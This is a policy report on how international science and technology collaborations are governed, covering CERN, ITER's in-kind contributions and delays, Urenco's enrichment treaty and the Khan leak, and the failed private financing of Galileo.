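CERN's Convention bars military work and requires results to be published or otherwise made generally available. These rules spare the members several disputes that other joint projects have to settle. Unlike Intelsat's members, they have no sales revenue to divide, so they need no formula linking votes to investment. A government that loses a vote may pay for an experiment it did not want, but its rivals do not gain a weapon or a market. CERN can also admit scientists from many countries without deciding how much each may know.

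In 1993 CERN released the software of the World Wide Web for anyone to use free of charge, despite its enormous commercial value, and gave its members no special rights to it. Governments would probably not have accepted this if they had founded CERN to develop information technology. A laboratory working on a valuable or dangerous technology, such as the "CERN for AI" that some people propose, could still have CERN's single site, budget and manager, but equal votes and open publication would be much harder to keep.

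The Convention requires members to help the laboratory exchange scientific information, but a member may withhold information if it believes that sharing it would harm its security. This exception has rarely mattered because CERN studies particles that have no known military use.

### How ITER divides a reactor

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei. ITER will heat two forms of hydrogen, deuterium and tritium, to about 150 million °C inside a doughnut-shaped steel chamber, while magnets keep the hot gas away from the walls. This type of reactor is called a tokamak. The aim is to produce about 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating, in pulses of 400 seconds. ITER will not generate electricity, but its members hope that what they learn from it will eventually lead to commercial power stations.

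ITER grew out of talks between the United States and the Soviet Union in the 1980s. In November 2006, China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea, the United States and Euratom, the EU's atomic energy community, signed a treaty to establish it. The treaty is published in the Official Journal of the European Union as *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2006). Europe, as the host, covers five-elevenths of the construction cost (about 45.5 per cent), and the other six members cover one-eleventh each (about 9.1 per cent).

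Each member has set up a domestic agency, a separate legal body that orders that member's parts from its own industry. The ITER Organization, with its staff in France, approves the design, checks and assembles the parts, and will run the reactor. Bernard Bigot, who had recently become director-general, described the process in *Nuclear physics pull together for fusion* (2015). For each package, the ITER Organization signed an agreement with the domestic agency that set out the specifications, and the agency then held its own tender and signed a contract with a company. The ITER Organization was therefore responsible for the whole reactor but had no direct contract with the companies that made most of it.

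The members also agreed to share what they learned. If a company or agency invents something for ITER, it can own the invention, but every other member gets a free licence to use it in publicly funded fusion research. For commercial fusion, the owner must offer the other members a licence on terms at least as good as those it gives anyone else. The rules are weaker for confidential know-how that a company already had. ITER can use this know-how to build and repair the reactor, but the company's government only has to make its best efforts to license it to other members or sell them the finished part.

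These rights help to explain why every member wanted to make the important parts. A company with a licence can copy a design, but its engineers still need to learn how to weld a steel chamber several storeys high to within a few millimetres. *Science* (2014) reported that six members were making superconducting cable for the magnets because all the partners wanted experience for what might become a lucrative industry. According to Antena 3's *Cum a ajuns Rusia să colaboreze la cel mai mare reactor termonuclear*, a Romanian report on an article in *The Economist*, Russia, Japan and Europe share the work on the exhaust system, and India and the United States share the work on the cooling system.

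### Why changes were slow and expensive

ITER's members priced the parts in the project's own currency, the ITER unit of account. A member receives a fixed credit for each part, whatever it eventually costs to make. This protects the other members from one country's cost overruns, but it makes changes difficult.

Suppose a change to one member's part would cost that member 5 units and save another member 20. The project would gain 15 units overall, but the first member would receive no extra credit for the added cost, so it has reason to refuse until someone offers to pay. At CERN, management could order the change and pay for it out of the common budget. Bigot wrote that ITER's members bickered over who should pay whenever such problems arose.

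The vacuum vessel, the steel chamber at the heart of the reactor, shows how this worked. Europe was originally to make seven of its nine sectors and South Korea two, but Europe made five and South Korea four. The two sets of manufacturers used different methods and allowed different margins of error. Each had to build its own trial pieces and get its own processes approved, and any change in one sector could affect the parts around it. Bigot estimated that the resulting exchanges between the central organisation, the agencies and the suppliers had already cost tens of millions of euros.

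Other delays had similar causes. In December 2011, builders finished a hall for winding the largest magnets, but it was still idle in 2015 because the contracts for its tools were late. In June 2013, disputes over the design stopped work on the reactor's foundations for eight months.

ITER's central organisation was also divided among the members. Each member supplied a deputy director-general, who ran a large department and was also that member's official representative. Management could not choose staff on ability alone, because the treaty required it to take members' contributions into account when distributing posts. Japan had the right to name the first director-general as compensation for losing the contest to host the reactor, and the partners let it name the second too.

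The ITER treaty requires the Council to be unanimous on matters such as the director-general, the total budget, the main management structure and how the members share the cost. On most other matters, the Council must seek consensus but can then vote, with votes weighted by contribution. In practice, *Science* reported, the Council acted only on unanimous decisions, with a devastating effect on cost and schedule. When domestic agencies disagreed with the central management, some of them put pressure on it through their governments' delegates.

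### The 2013 assessment

The treaty usefully provides for an independent assessment of ITER's management every two years. The third, in 2013, was by far the harshest. Its assessors were three Americans led by William Madia, a former head of two US national laboratories. They warned that the project "could drift out of control", according to Physics Today's *Turmoil at ITER continues* (2014). They called the leadership weak and told the Council to act like a board of directors.

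Their main recommendations were to replace the director-general, Osamu Motojima, sooner than planned, cut the number of senior managers and draw up a realistic schedule. Fusion Power Associates' *ITER Council Focuses on Management* (2014) adds that they wanted a simpler bureaucracy and a stronger nuclear safety culture. The Council shared the full report only with a small group of managers and delegates, but *The New Yorker* obtained and published the summary.

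Robert Iotti, the Council's chairman, said that some of the obstacles were outside Director-General Motojima's control and that the members had knowingly built inefficiency into the organisation. A 2011 assessment by an Indian team had raised many of the same problems, with little effect. Iotti thought the Council's attitude had changed since then. Senator Dianne Feinstein's threat to remove all American money for ITER from the next budget may have contributed to this change.

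Reviewers also found problems in the European agency. The consultancy Ernst & Young concluded in a report for the European Parliament that the agency had not been ready to operate when it became independent in 2007 (Research Professional News, *Bad Iter management puts project at risk, warns report*, 2013). The EU's auditors later noted that the agency still had no system for regularly tracking how much each contract's cost differed from what was expected, according to a European Parliament summary. Because Europe was responsible for nearly half of the project, a stronger central organisation could not have solved all of ITER's problems.

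### Reform without changing the treaty

The Council approved reforms in February 2014, and Bigot took over in March 2015 after insisting on full authority over the project. The domestic agencies remained legally separate, but their heads joined a new executive board that met at least once a month to settle disputes. Teams of 20 to 50 people from the centre and the agencies worked on shared technical problems. It was too late to give the vacuum vessel to a single manufacturer, so one of these teams had to anticipate where the sectors might not fit.

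Bigot also asked the members to contribute to a reserve fund in proportion to their shares. Without one, a director-general could decide on a change but not pay for it. Based on industrial experience, he estimated that the reserve needed to be about 20 per cent of manufacturing costs, and he called it naive not to have created one earlier. The LHC's members had also left it with little reserve, and its overrun was close to 20 per cent.

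The reforms gave ITER a manager with authority over the project and some money to exercise that authority, which brought it closer to what CERN had from the start. They did not change who made which parts and could not undo earlier delays.

### Twenty years of new dates

| When | Expected start of experiments | Cost estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 2015 or 2016 | About €5 billion to build |
| Early 2014 | 2020 officially, about 2023 more realistically | At least €16 billion |
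| 2016 plan | 2025 | About €20 billion |
| 2024 plan | 2034 | About €5 billion more |

These cost figures are only a rough guide. Most of the spending takes place inside seven different systems of wages, prices and accounting, and nobody pays a single bill for the whole reactor. In 2014 the US Energy Department estimated that the American share alone would cost between $3.9 billion and $6.5 billion. If every member's share were equally expensive for its size, the total would have been between $43 billion and $71 billion:

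$3.9 billion ÷ 0.091 ≈ $43 billion

$6.5 billion ÷ 0.091 ≈ $71 billion

The official estimate at the time was equivalent to about $22 billion. The American figures include large allowances for delay and risk, so ITER was not necessarily going to cost $71 billion. The gap between the estimates shows how hard it was for any government to know what the whole project cost. GAO found that the department could not set a firm baseline for its own share, partly because the international schedule was unreliable.

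Two manufacturing faults contributed to the latest delay. In late 2021 engineers found leaks in the thermal shield, which keeps heat away from the cold magnets. Chlorine left over from silver-plating had combined with mechanical stress to crack the cooling pipes. ITER decided to replace about 23 km of piping and lifted a large section of the reactor back out of its pit for repair, according to Sözcü's *35 ülke birleşti 23 bin tonluk dev makine yaptı ama çalıştıramıyor*. Physics Today's *ITER appears unstoppable despite recent setbacks* reported in 2023 that the edges of some vessel sectors were also too uneven to weld together.

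South Korea made all the thermal shields and all the vessel sectors then on site. A single supplier working for a central buyer could have made the same mistakes, so it would be wrong to blame both faults on the division of work among countries. ITER was already years late before anyone found the cracks, so they explain only part of the delay.

Comparing only the starting dates also overstates the delay in the 2024 plan. Under the 2016 plan, ITER would have produced a brief, largely symbolic first plasma (the hot gas in which fusion takes place) in 2025 and then stopped for years of further assembly. Under the new plan, it will start later with a much more complete machine. Bug.hr's *Pomaknuti rokovi za početak rada fuzijskog reaktora ITER, najavljeno i povećanje troškova* reports that the magnets should reach full energy in 2036, three years later than previously planned, and that experiments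 with deuterium and tritium should begin in 2039, four years later. The members endorsed the approach in November 2024 but asked for lower costs and risks, according to ITER Organization's *35th ITER Council* (2024).

Progress since then has been better. ITER Organization's *37th ITER Council Meeting* (2025) reported that the project was slightly ahead of schedule and under its planned spending for 2024 and 2025. Europe delivered the last vessel sector in October 2026 (World Nuclear News, *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector*, 2026). On 25–26 November workers installed the seventh of nine modules, each made up of a vessel sector with its magnets and thermal shield. The last two should follow by mid-2027 (Voltgrid News, *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift*, 2026). The earlier target for the final module was December 2027 (24tv.ua, *Ключевую деталь термоядерного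 реактора ITER собирали 16 лет, но теперь она прибыла*).

ITER is ahead of its current schedule, which was easier to meet than the original because its managers drew it up after they knew about the faults. This is still an improvement, since they missed several earlier schedules within a few years of setting them. According to Antena 3, private investment in fusion companies rose from about $7 billion in 2024 to an estimated $10 billion in 2025, and the American company Commonwealth Fusion Systems expects its first plasma by 2027. Its machine is much smaller than ITER, but if private companies build working power stations first, ITER's members will have paid for knowledge that others obtained sooner.

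### The case for paying in parts

When members pay in parts, the work stays at home, which gives their parliaments a reason to keep funding the project. This advantage does not appear in the schedule. Alexei Likhachev, the head of Russia's state nuclear company Rosatom, said that Russia had revived its superconductor industry for ITER (Юрьева, *Лихачев оценил готовность реакторного комплекса ИТЭР в 85%*). Likhachev has an interest in praising the project, but the industrial benefit is plausible.

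The American record gives this argument some support. The United States left ITER in the late 1990s, while it was still being designed, and returned in 2003. After American companies had received manufacturing work, Feinstein and other Senate critics tried to end the country's participation but failed. However, a member that stays can still delay the project by paying for its parts too slowly. In 2014 the head of the American agency warned that the government's budget request for the following year would delay its deliveries further.

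Bigot acknowledged the benefits of sharing out the work but concluded that the drawbacks had come to outweigh them. Neither side can easily prove its case, because nobody knows which governments would have joined if asked for cash.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine was a much harder test of ITER's political strength. The EU cut Russia out of its research programmes and imposed wide sanctions, but Russia stayed in ITER. It supplies one of the large ring-shaped magnets, devices for heating the plasma and equipment that protects the magnets' power supply. In November 2026 a Russian institute agreed to send specialists to France to commission its electrical equipment, with the first group due in early 2027 and the work lasting until 2031. The institute said that sanctions had made the negotiations slow and difficult, according to RusCable, a Russian trade website.

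The parts that members supply help hold the partnership together. Pietro Barabaschi, the current director-general, told *The Economist* that ITER could replace any member's contribution, but that finding a substitute might take time. The treaty matters at least as much, because it contains no procedure for expelling a member. A member that withdraws also still owes its full share of the construction cost, so Russia would save little by leaving. Realtid's *Därför fortsätter samarbetet mellan ryska och europeiska forskare* contrasts this with CERN, which ended Russia's status as an observer. But Russia had never been a full member of CERN, so CERN did not have to expel a state whose contributions its budget depended on.

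This arrangement therefore keeps ITER going but makes it dependent on a government that the EU regards as a threat. Members of the European Parliament have asked whether the EU plans to reduce that dependence, but doing so quickly would probably delay the project again.

### How much the comparison can explain

The difference in how members pay is a better explanation for ITER's problems than the number of governments, since CERN had about twenty members when it built the LHC and ITER has seven. But the two organisations also differed in other ways. CERN could decide by majority, and its Director-General controlled the budget and the design.

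CERN itself is evidence that payment in parts can work. Universities and institutes around the world built the LHC's two largest detectors, mostly from parts they made themselves, and CERN paid less than a quarter of the cost. The United States and other non-member countries also supplied equipment for the accelerator. In 2007 the supports of an American-built magnet broke during a pressure test, and CERN and the American laboratory had to repair the whole set of magnets. The fault caused some delay, but not years of argument about who was in charge. The detectors' builders had a strong reason to make the parts fit, because they would use the finished machine for their own research.

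This suggests that weak central authority and the lack of a reserve did more damage at ITER than payment in parts alone. But weak authority is hard to separate from payment in parts, because governments that want their own industries to build the parts are also reluctant to let an outsider manage those industries.

ITER was also harder to build than the LHC. CERN had been building accelerators for forty years when it approved the LHC, and it could install the new machine in an existing tunnel and feed it particles from older accelerators. ITER had to recruit a staff, finish a design and build a laboratory from nothing, for a reactor with six times the plasma volume of the largest tokamak now running. It also needed a nuclear licence from the French authorities. Even with CERN's budget and management, ITER would almost certainly have been late and expensive, but it could have avoided leaving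 a finished magnet hall idle for lack of tools.

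## Urenco: a shared company for a technology that can make weapons

ITER's members share most of what they learn from their reactor. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany, by contrast, founded Urenco to sell uranium enrichment around the world while keeping the method secret.

Urenco's service is uranium enrichment. Only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that can sustain a chain reaction, and most reactors need fuel with 3 to 5 per cent. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is slightly heavier. According to Urenco's *Annual report and accounts 2025*, the company heats a uranium compound until it becomes a gas and feeds it into fast-spinning machines called centrifuges. The heavier uranium moves towards the wall, which leaves a slightly higher proportion of uranium-235 near the middle. One centrifuge enriches the gas only slightly, so the gas has to pass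 through a long series of them, called a cascade.

A bomb typically needs uranium that is about 90 per cent uranium-235, and the type of centrifuge that makes reactor fuel can produce it by repeating the process. A plant that has made reactor fuel has already done about three-quarters of the work of making bomb material, measured in separative work units (SWU), because it has removed most of the other uranium atoms. Out of 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235. To reach 4 per cent without losing any of the 7, a plant must remove 825 of the other 993. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) treats 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for one bomb. Producing that much from natural uranium takes about 6,000 SWU, and Urenco's plants can perform 17.2 million SWU a year.

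### The Treaty of Almelo

When the three governments began to negotiate, the United States and the Soviet Union had a near-monopoly on enrichment, according to *URENCO 1970‒2020* (2020), a brochure from the Laka Foundation, a Dutch documentation centre critical of nuclear power. The governments expected many new power stations and wanted Europe to have its own supply of fuel. Each government already had a centrifuge programme. They signed a treaty in the Dutch town of Almelo on 4 March 1970, and it came into force in July 1971.

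The treaty, which is also available as UK Government's *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process* (1971), separates the business from the control of the technology. The present arrangement has five layers:

| Layer | Who is responsible | Main tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | The British government, the Dutch government and two German utilities, with a third each | Providing capital and receiving profits |
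| Political control | The Joint Committee, with one representative from each of the three governments | Exports, new sites, changes of ownership and common security rules |
| Security | An agency in each country | Applying the security rules and authorising visitors |
| Inspection | The IAEA, Euratom and national regulators | Checking that no uranium goes missing |
| Management | Urenco's board and executives | Customers, contracts, budgets and expansion |

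Each government could take an equal share in the joint companies or name a commercial body to do so. The utilities E.ON and RWE now own the German share, according to Power Technology's *Urenco signs uranium deal with EDF*. But the German government still has the same vote on the Joint Committee as the British and Dutch governments, so it does not need to own any of the company to have control over the technology. The British and Dutch governments have a potential conflict of interest, because they profit from exports that they must also judge for their security risks. The other governments' vetoes partly protect against this.

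The founders also had to merge three national programmes of uneven value. Each government gave the joint companies free use of its existing inventions. Three experts, one from each country, then assessed how much each programme had contributed to the first joint plant, and the governments received royalties accordingly. New inventions from the joint programme belonged to the companies. A government that wanted to start its own commercial centrifuge research had to offer the project to the companies first and give them four months to accept.

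The governments promised not to help any country without nuclear weapons to acquire them. They also barred the joint companies from producing weapons-grade uranium for bombs, even for Britain, which already had nuclear weapons. Euratom was to inspect the Dutch and German plants, while Britain at first applied its own accounting rules. Separate agreements covered the IAEA's inspections.

### What unanimity slows down

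The Joint Committee has no procedure for overriding a member that refuses to agree. Intelsat's interim rules lowered the required majority for some decisions after 60 days, but under the Treaty of Almelo a disagreement leaves things as they are. This suits a body that controls dangerous exports, because the technology is not exported without an agreement. Governments can take a dispute about the treaty's meaning to arbitration, but any of them can block this on security grounds.

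The rule could have made the business unworkable if the committee had voted on everything. Until the companies had built their first 350,000 SWU of annual capacity, the committee also had to approve any terms in their main contracts that had large financial consequences. Since then its powers have mostly concerned security, research grants and the structure of the companies. In 2025, for example, Urenco's board approved a second expansion of the Almelo plant, whereas a new site would have needed the agreement of all three governments.

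The founders also made sure that a partner unwilling to fund growth could not leave another short of fuel. The companies must try to meet every order from customers in the three countries. If they cannot finance the extra capacity this requires, the customer's country can provide the missing money, and they must then build it.

Unanimity makes it harder for owners to leave. Any change in the composition of the joint companies needs the committee's approval, so each government can veto a buyer for another's shares. The British government announced in 2013 that it planned to sell its third, but still owns it. Price was probably another obstacle, since few buyers would pay full price for a company whose exports three governments can block. The governments accept that their shares are hard to sell because they want to know who owns the centrifuges.

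### The Khan leak

In 1972 the Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan took a job with FDO, a Dutch subcontractor to UCN, the Dutch partner in Urenco. He worked there for about three years and spent a short time at the Almelo plant as a translator. In 1975 he returned to Pakistan and later led a centrifuge programme that produced uranium for nuclear weapons.

Norman Lamont, a junior British energy minister, described the failures to Parliament in December 1979 (Hansard, 1979). He said that people from outside the three countries could see confidential information only with the Joint Committee's express agreement, but that nobody had asked the committee about Khan or told it that he had left for Pakistan. The treaty also required members to report a suspected breach "without delay", yet the committee did not learn of this one until long afterwards.

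In September 1976 Frits Veerman, a technical photographer at FDO, warned Dutch officials that Khan had asked him the year before to photograph centrifuge drawings at Khan's home. Veerman had also received several offers of a free trip to Pakistan, according to a later government review on Officiële Bekendmakingen, the Dutch official publications website. Britain did not ask for a full report until April 1979, after allegations appeared in the press. The Dutch government gave the committee its interim findings that June.

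A working group of officials from several Dutch ministries finished its investigation in October 1979. In the version of its report published in February 1980, the group said it could not prove beyond doubt that Khan had deliberately taken secret data or passed it to a foreign power. But it considered it plausible that Pakistan had gained centrifuge knowledge through him, according to *Kamer krijgt zeer gekuiste versie van Khan-rapport*, an article on Kernenergie in Nederland, a Dutch site critical of nuclear power. The public version left out that Khan had been in a position to copy one of the most advanced designs of the time. The ministries released the original in December 2005, according to openresearch.amsterdam's *Investigative report Kahn-affair (1979)*.

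The three governments shared minimum security standards, but each country applied them on its own territory. The Joint Committee could ask a national agency for a report only if it had some reason to do so. The country where a breach took place was solely responsible for investigating and prosecuting it. The government best placed to discover the leak therefore also had the most reason to be embarrassed by it. This may explain the delay, but British officials had still received no satisfactory explanation by the end of 1979. Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher told Parliament that one question for the Dutch inquiry was how far officials had understood the significance of what Khan was doing (Hansard, 1980).

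Subcontracting made responsibility even less clear. Khan was not a Urenco employee, and the Labour MP Tam Dalyell told the Commons that it was uncertain whether FDO or the Dutch security service had vetted him. International inspectors could not have caught him either, because they check for missing uranium and he took knowledge.

In September 1979 the Joint Committee concluded that its security rules were adequate in principle, according to the energy secretary's answer in Hansard (1979). It asked experts to improve some details, strengthened the monitoring of how each country applied the rules, and required regular reports from the national security authorities. Urenco also reviewed its own procedures. Britain stayed in the partnership. In November 1978 it had put export controls on certain electrical inverters, which can power centrifuges, and in 1979 it extended the controls to components.

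The new monitoring addressed the main weakness, but it did not stop every later leak. In the late 1980s German engineers who had worked for another Urenco contractor passed centrifuge designs to Iraq. A Dutch court convicted Khan in his absence, but an appeal court overturned the conviction because of a procedural error. By the time of a 2006 debate in the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, his criminal file had disappeared.

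Urenco therefore failed to keep dangerous knowledge under control. Kernenergie in Nederland recounts that Khan confessed in 2004 to having sold nuclear technology to North Korea, Libya and Iran. Pakistan might have built a bomb without him, but he probably saved it years of work. Dalyell argued that the theory of the bomb was already widely known, and that the more valuable information was how to make the parts and which companies could supply them.

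### Plants in the United States and France

The three governments later allowed their centrifuges to operate in two other countries, but only after signing a treaty with each. The 1992 Treaty of Washington, reproduced in umweltFAIRaendern's *URENCO Vertrag von Washington* (2012), provided for a US joint venture using the European process. Urenco now runs the American plant itself, in Eunice, New Mexico.

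France posed a different problem because its state-controlled company, Areva, was both a customer and a competitor. Areva had long enriched uranium by gaseous diffusion, which needs far more electricity than centrifuges, and it wanted to switch to Urenco's centrifuges. The British, Dutch, German and French governments signed a treaty in Cardiff in July 2005 (UK Government, *Agreement between the UK, the Netherlands, Germany and France regarding centrifuge technology*). The treaty came into force a year later, according to the copy published by the Laka Foundation.

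Urenco moved its centrifuge development and manufacturing into a separate business, the Enrichment Technology Company (ETC), and Areva then bought half of it. Urenco and Orano, Areva's successor, therefore compete to sell enrichment but jointly own the company that makes their centrifuges. ETC has to keep its designs secret even from most of its owners' employees.

ETC supplies its centrifuges as black boxes, so a customer can operate them but may not open or copy them. ETC's own staff assemble and install the machines. The operator controls the flow of gas in and out and can measure the results, but does not learn how to make the parts inside. This allowed France and the United States to have modern plants on their own soil without receiving the design.

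The arrangement protects the design from the people who run a plant, but not from those who develop or manufacture the centrifuges. Khan worked for an engineering subcontractor, so black-box supply alone would not have stopped him. The arrangement also depends on the host government keeping its promises, because it could seize one of the thousands of centrifuges on its territory and take it apart. This risk was fairly small with France and the United States, which were allies and already had nuclear weapons and enrichment plants. A country that wanted its first bomb would have a much stronger reason to seize a centrifuge.

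### Commercial success and expansion

Urenco has produced a technology that works. Its capacity has grown to almost fifty times the initial figure in the treaty. In October 2025, RBC's *Bloomberg описал, как Европа укрепляет цепочку поставок ядерного топлива* reported that its plants served about a third of the world market, second only to Russia's Rosatom. In 2025 Urenco earned a net profit of €249 million on revenue of €2.1 billion, had more than 50 customers in over 20 countries and met all its delivery commitments.

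In 2020 the enrichment market had too much capacity and low prices, and Urenco was planning to shrink by 2030, according to World Nuclear News' *Urenco expansion plans to fuel nuclear growth*. Demand recovered as Western countries tried to replace Russian fuel after the invasion of Ukraine and as governments returned to nuclear power. Urenco also cites data centres' need for electricity. The value of its orders rose from €21.3 billion at the end of 2025 to €27.3 billion in June 2026, according to its *Half year 2026 unaudited financial results* (2026). Half-year revenue fell from €830 million to €645 million, which the company attributes mainly to the timing of deliveries.

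Urenco plans to install 4.6 million SWU of new annual capacity by 2036, more than a quarter of what it has now. At Almelo it is adding two production lines of 750,000 SWU each, the second of which should come online in 2030, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *URENCO enrichment capacity expansion plans* (2026). Another 700,000 SWU at Eunice should be complete in 2027, and a new plant there will add 2.1 million between 2032 and 2036. That leaves about 300,000 for the plant at Gronau in Germany.

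Total capacity will probably grow by less than 4.6 million SWU, because older centrifuges wear out. In 2025 Urenco started three new cascades in the United States, yet its worldwide capacity fell from 17.3 to 17.2 million SWU. It is refurbishing cascades at all four sites to limit such losses.

Urenco's recent record on time and cost is good. The Vanguard USA's *Urenco USA hits 75% of its New Mexico enrichment expansion* reports that six of the eight new cascades in the current American expansion were running by October 2026, ahead of schedule and on budget by the company's account. But adding centrifuges to an existing building is much easier than starting in a new country. POWER's *America's Only Commercial Uranium Enricher Is Privately Building a New Plant* reports that the project was first planned for Louisiana and that construction in New Mexico began only in 2006. The plant started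 production in 2010, eighteen years after the Treaty of Washington.

Customers now finance much of this growth indirectly, by signing long contracts before Urenco builds. Urenco failed to win grants from the US Energy Department for domestic enrichment, but decided in June 2026 to build the new American plant with private money. Urenco USA (2026) reports more than $5 billion of private investment at the site since 2006. Governments still help create the demand, since the United States has restricted imports of Russian uranium and intends to end them by 2028.

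Urenco has also largely achieved its founders' political aim of a European fuel supply independent of the superpowers. In 2024, according to RBC, the Netherlands, Britain and Germany together provided 31 per cent of American supplies of enriched uranium, while Russia provided 20 per cent. The partnership has survived a basic disagreement about nuclear power. Germany closed its last nuclear power stations in 2023, but Urenco is still installing new centrifuges at Gronau, in Germany.

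## Galileo: a satellite navigation system that private investors would not finance

The EU asked private companies to pay for most of the deployment of Galileo, its satellite navigation system, under a planned concession that would let them earn their money back from users. It had no customers signed to long contracts in advance, which are what allow Urenco to build new plants with private money. The talks collapsed in 2007, and the EU paid for the whole system itself.

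### Why Europe wanted its own signal

A navigation receiver works out where it is by timing radio signals from satellites. It needs signals from at least four satellites at once because it has to calculate three coordinates and the error in its own clock. In the 1990s two countries had satellite navigation systems, both under military control. The United States let anyone use the civilian signal of its Global Positioning System (GPS) free of charge, but until May 2000 it deliberately made that signal less accurate than the military one.

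European transport, telephone networks and banks were coming to depend on GPS for positions and precise time. The European Commission's *Galileo at a Cross-Road* (2007) warned that without Galileo, Europe would be the only major economy lacking its own satellite navigation system. Galileo was supposed to rely mainly on private money, but the paper pointed out that the American, Russian and Chinese systems all relied entirely on public money.

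Some governments also wanted to strengthen the European space industry, and others wanted a system their armed forces could use. The European Court of Auditors' *The Management of the Galileo Programme's Development and Validation Phase* (2009) criticises the Commission for never deciding which aims came first.

Galileo was designed to have 30 satellites at a height of about 23,000 km. They would offer a free open service like GPS and pick up distress signals for rescue services. Aircraft and ships would get a guaranteed service that warned them quickly of errors. Paying customers could use two extra encrypted signals, and the police, emergency services and armed forces would have a separate encrypted service.

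### The plan for a concession

In November 2000 the Commission estimated that Galileo would cost €3.33 billion, with €1.18 billion for studies and development and €2.15 billion for deployment. The public sector would pay €1.8 billion, covering all of the studies and development and about €620 million of deployment. Private companies would have to pay the other €1.53 billion of deployment, or 71 per cent. In March 2002 the member states agreed that the private share of deployment should be at least two-thirds. Running the system and replacing old satellites would cost another €220 million a year. The Commission expected the business to be attractive enough to need no subsidies after 2007.

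The concession also made it easier for governments to agree. Their arguments over military use and private funding had delayed approval of full development by 15 months. According to the European Court of Auditors, the Commission proposed a partnership with industry to win political consensus. The Commission paid for several studies of the idea but never estimated what Galileo would cost if the EU bought it outright, so it had nothing to compare the companies' offers with.

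The Commission and ESA set up a temporary body, the Galileo Joint Undertaking, which began work in September 2003. Its main task was to negotiate the concession. It also had to supervise ESA's development of the first satellites, manage research grants and bring in EGNOS, an existing European project that makes GPS more accurate. A Chinese public research centre and an Israeli company later joined with small contributions of €5 million and €4 million.

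The Joint Undertaking was supposed to choose a winner by the end of 2004 and have a contract signed a year later. Its new team, which had never negotiated a concession, issued the first tender documents within eight months of the Joint Undertaking's opening and hired outside advisers only afterwards. The documents did not deal with most of the known difficulties. The companies submitted bids without firm prices and with so many conditions that the Joint Undertaking could not properly compare them.

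### Why the talks collapsed

Most of the money in the Commission's forecasts for satellite navigation would go to companies that sold receivers, maps and services. A company can sell a satnav that uses the open signal without paying the satellite operator anything. The forecasts still made Galileo look like an excellent investment, because consultants predicted that the world market would be worth about €450 billion a year from 2025, and European industry hoped for a third of it.

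The operator could charge only for the special services. Suppose that investors wanted a return of 10 per cent a year on their €1.53 billion over 20 years. They would need about €180 million a year, on top of the running costs:

180 + 220 = €400 million a year

The companies would have had to earn this revenue from users who could already get a GPS position free. IJGlobal's *GALILEO Satellite Navigation System* explains that the operator also had to encourage other businesses to develop services well before its own satellites were ready. The most likely large customers were public authorities, but nobody knew how much they would use the encrypted service. The companies therefore wanted the EU to cover the risk of low demand, although the plan had always assigned that risk to them.

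Private investors were also reluctant to take on the risk of a design they had not chosen. In an ordinary concession, the same group designs, builds, finances and runs the project, so it pays for its own mistakes. But ESA had designed Galileo, and the satellites would carry new parts, including atomic clocks, that nobody had tested in space. If the clocks performed badly, the operator would lose revenue because of a decision ESA had made before the operator took over.

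Liability was a further problem. If a false signal contributed to a plane crash, the victims could sue the operator even without a contract. The operator could not limit its liability in advance, as companies often do in contracts with customers, and no established form of insurance covered such claims.

The EU might have obtained better terms if the bidders had been competing. Three groups had qualified, but one, led by the satellite operator Eutelsat, withdrew in the summer of 2004. The other two proposed to merge in May 2005, and the Joint Undertaking accepted, hoping for a better offer. It now had one bidder and still no estimate of what ordinary public purchasing would cost, so it had no good way to tell whether the offer was expensive.

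The merged group had eight partners, among them Alcatel, EADS, Thales and Inmarsat. The Commission later observed that the partners were mostly interested in building the system, and that companies experienced in selling services should have led the group. A manufacturer earns its profit when it delivers a satellite, so it has less reason than an operator to accept a low construction price in return for income many years later.

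Governments then held up the talks for the second half of 2005 by disputing who would belong to the group and where its headquarters and control centres would go. Karel Van Miert, a former European commissioner, mediated an agreement that December. It replaced the planned main control centre and backup with two identical centres, and divided the work between Germany and Italy. The dispute delayed technical development by four and a half months and, together with the settlement, added €103 million to its cost.

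Serious negotiations began only in January 2006. Both sides initialled a non-binding outline of terms that November, but the talks stopped early in 2007. According to the European Commission's *Progressing Galileo* (2007), the member states formally ended them on 8 June.

The Commission blamed the failure mainly on the companies' inability to agree among themselves. It also admitted that it had been wrong to think the private sector would accept the market risk. The misjudgement about risk seems more important. Even a united group would have had to compete with a free signal, and companies that expected good profits would have had more reason to settle their disputes.

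### The cost and the auditors' findings

By May 2007 the programme was five years behind its original timetable. The auditors compared the first estimates with those made in 2007 and 2008:

| Cost (€ million) | 2000 | 2007–08 |
|---|---|---|
| Studies | 80 | 80 |
| Development and testing | 1,100 | 2,100 |
| Deployment | 2,150 | 3,400 |
| Total | 3,330 | 5,580 |
| Public share | 1,800 | 5,580 |

The total rose by about two-thirds, but the cost to the public more than tripled because the private contribution disappeared.

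The development budget had been too low from the start. It contained no explicit reserve, although space programmes typically need one of 10 to 40 per cent. Even a 40 per cent reserve, or €440 million, would have covered less than half of the eventual overrun. The budget also left out security requirements. Officials added these in 2004 at an estimated cost of €120 million, and they led to about 1,000 requests for changes.

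ESA had little choice of contractor, because Europe's leading space companies had formed a joint venture in 2000 to build Galileo. ESA found that the venture was badly managed and chose subcontractors to spread the work around rather than to save time or money. In December 2007 ESA took over as prime contractor, and it expected the change to add €544 million to the cost of development.

The European Court of Auditors found that nobody had effectively been in charge. The Joint Undertaking was supposed to supervise ESA's work, but ESA sat on its board and had as many votes as the Commission. Because every board decision required consensus, ESA could block any attempt to correct its work. In practice, it worked under its own rules without supervision.

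The Joint Undertaking also had little authority because everyone knew it would soon close. The Commission had proposed a successor in July 2003, before the Joint Undertaking had opened. Between 1999 and 2006 the Commission gave the management of Galileo, or technical support for it, to six temporary bodies in turn. The successor was still recruiting staff when the last handover took place at the end of 2006.

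The auditors blamed the Commission most of all for leaving the programme "without a helmsman". The Joint Undertaking postponed the concession deadline by a year every year, but never questioned in its official reports whether a deal was possible. The Commission repeated these optimistic reports to governments and took no significant corrective action until March 2007. It acknowledged the delays when the audit came out, according to *EU satnav project ill-conceived* (2009).

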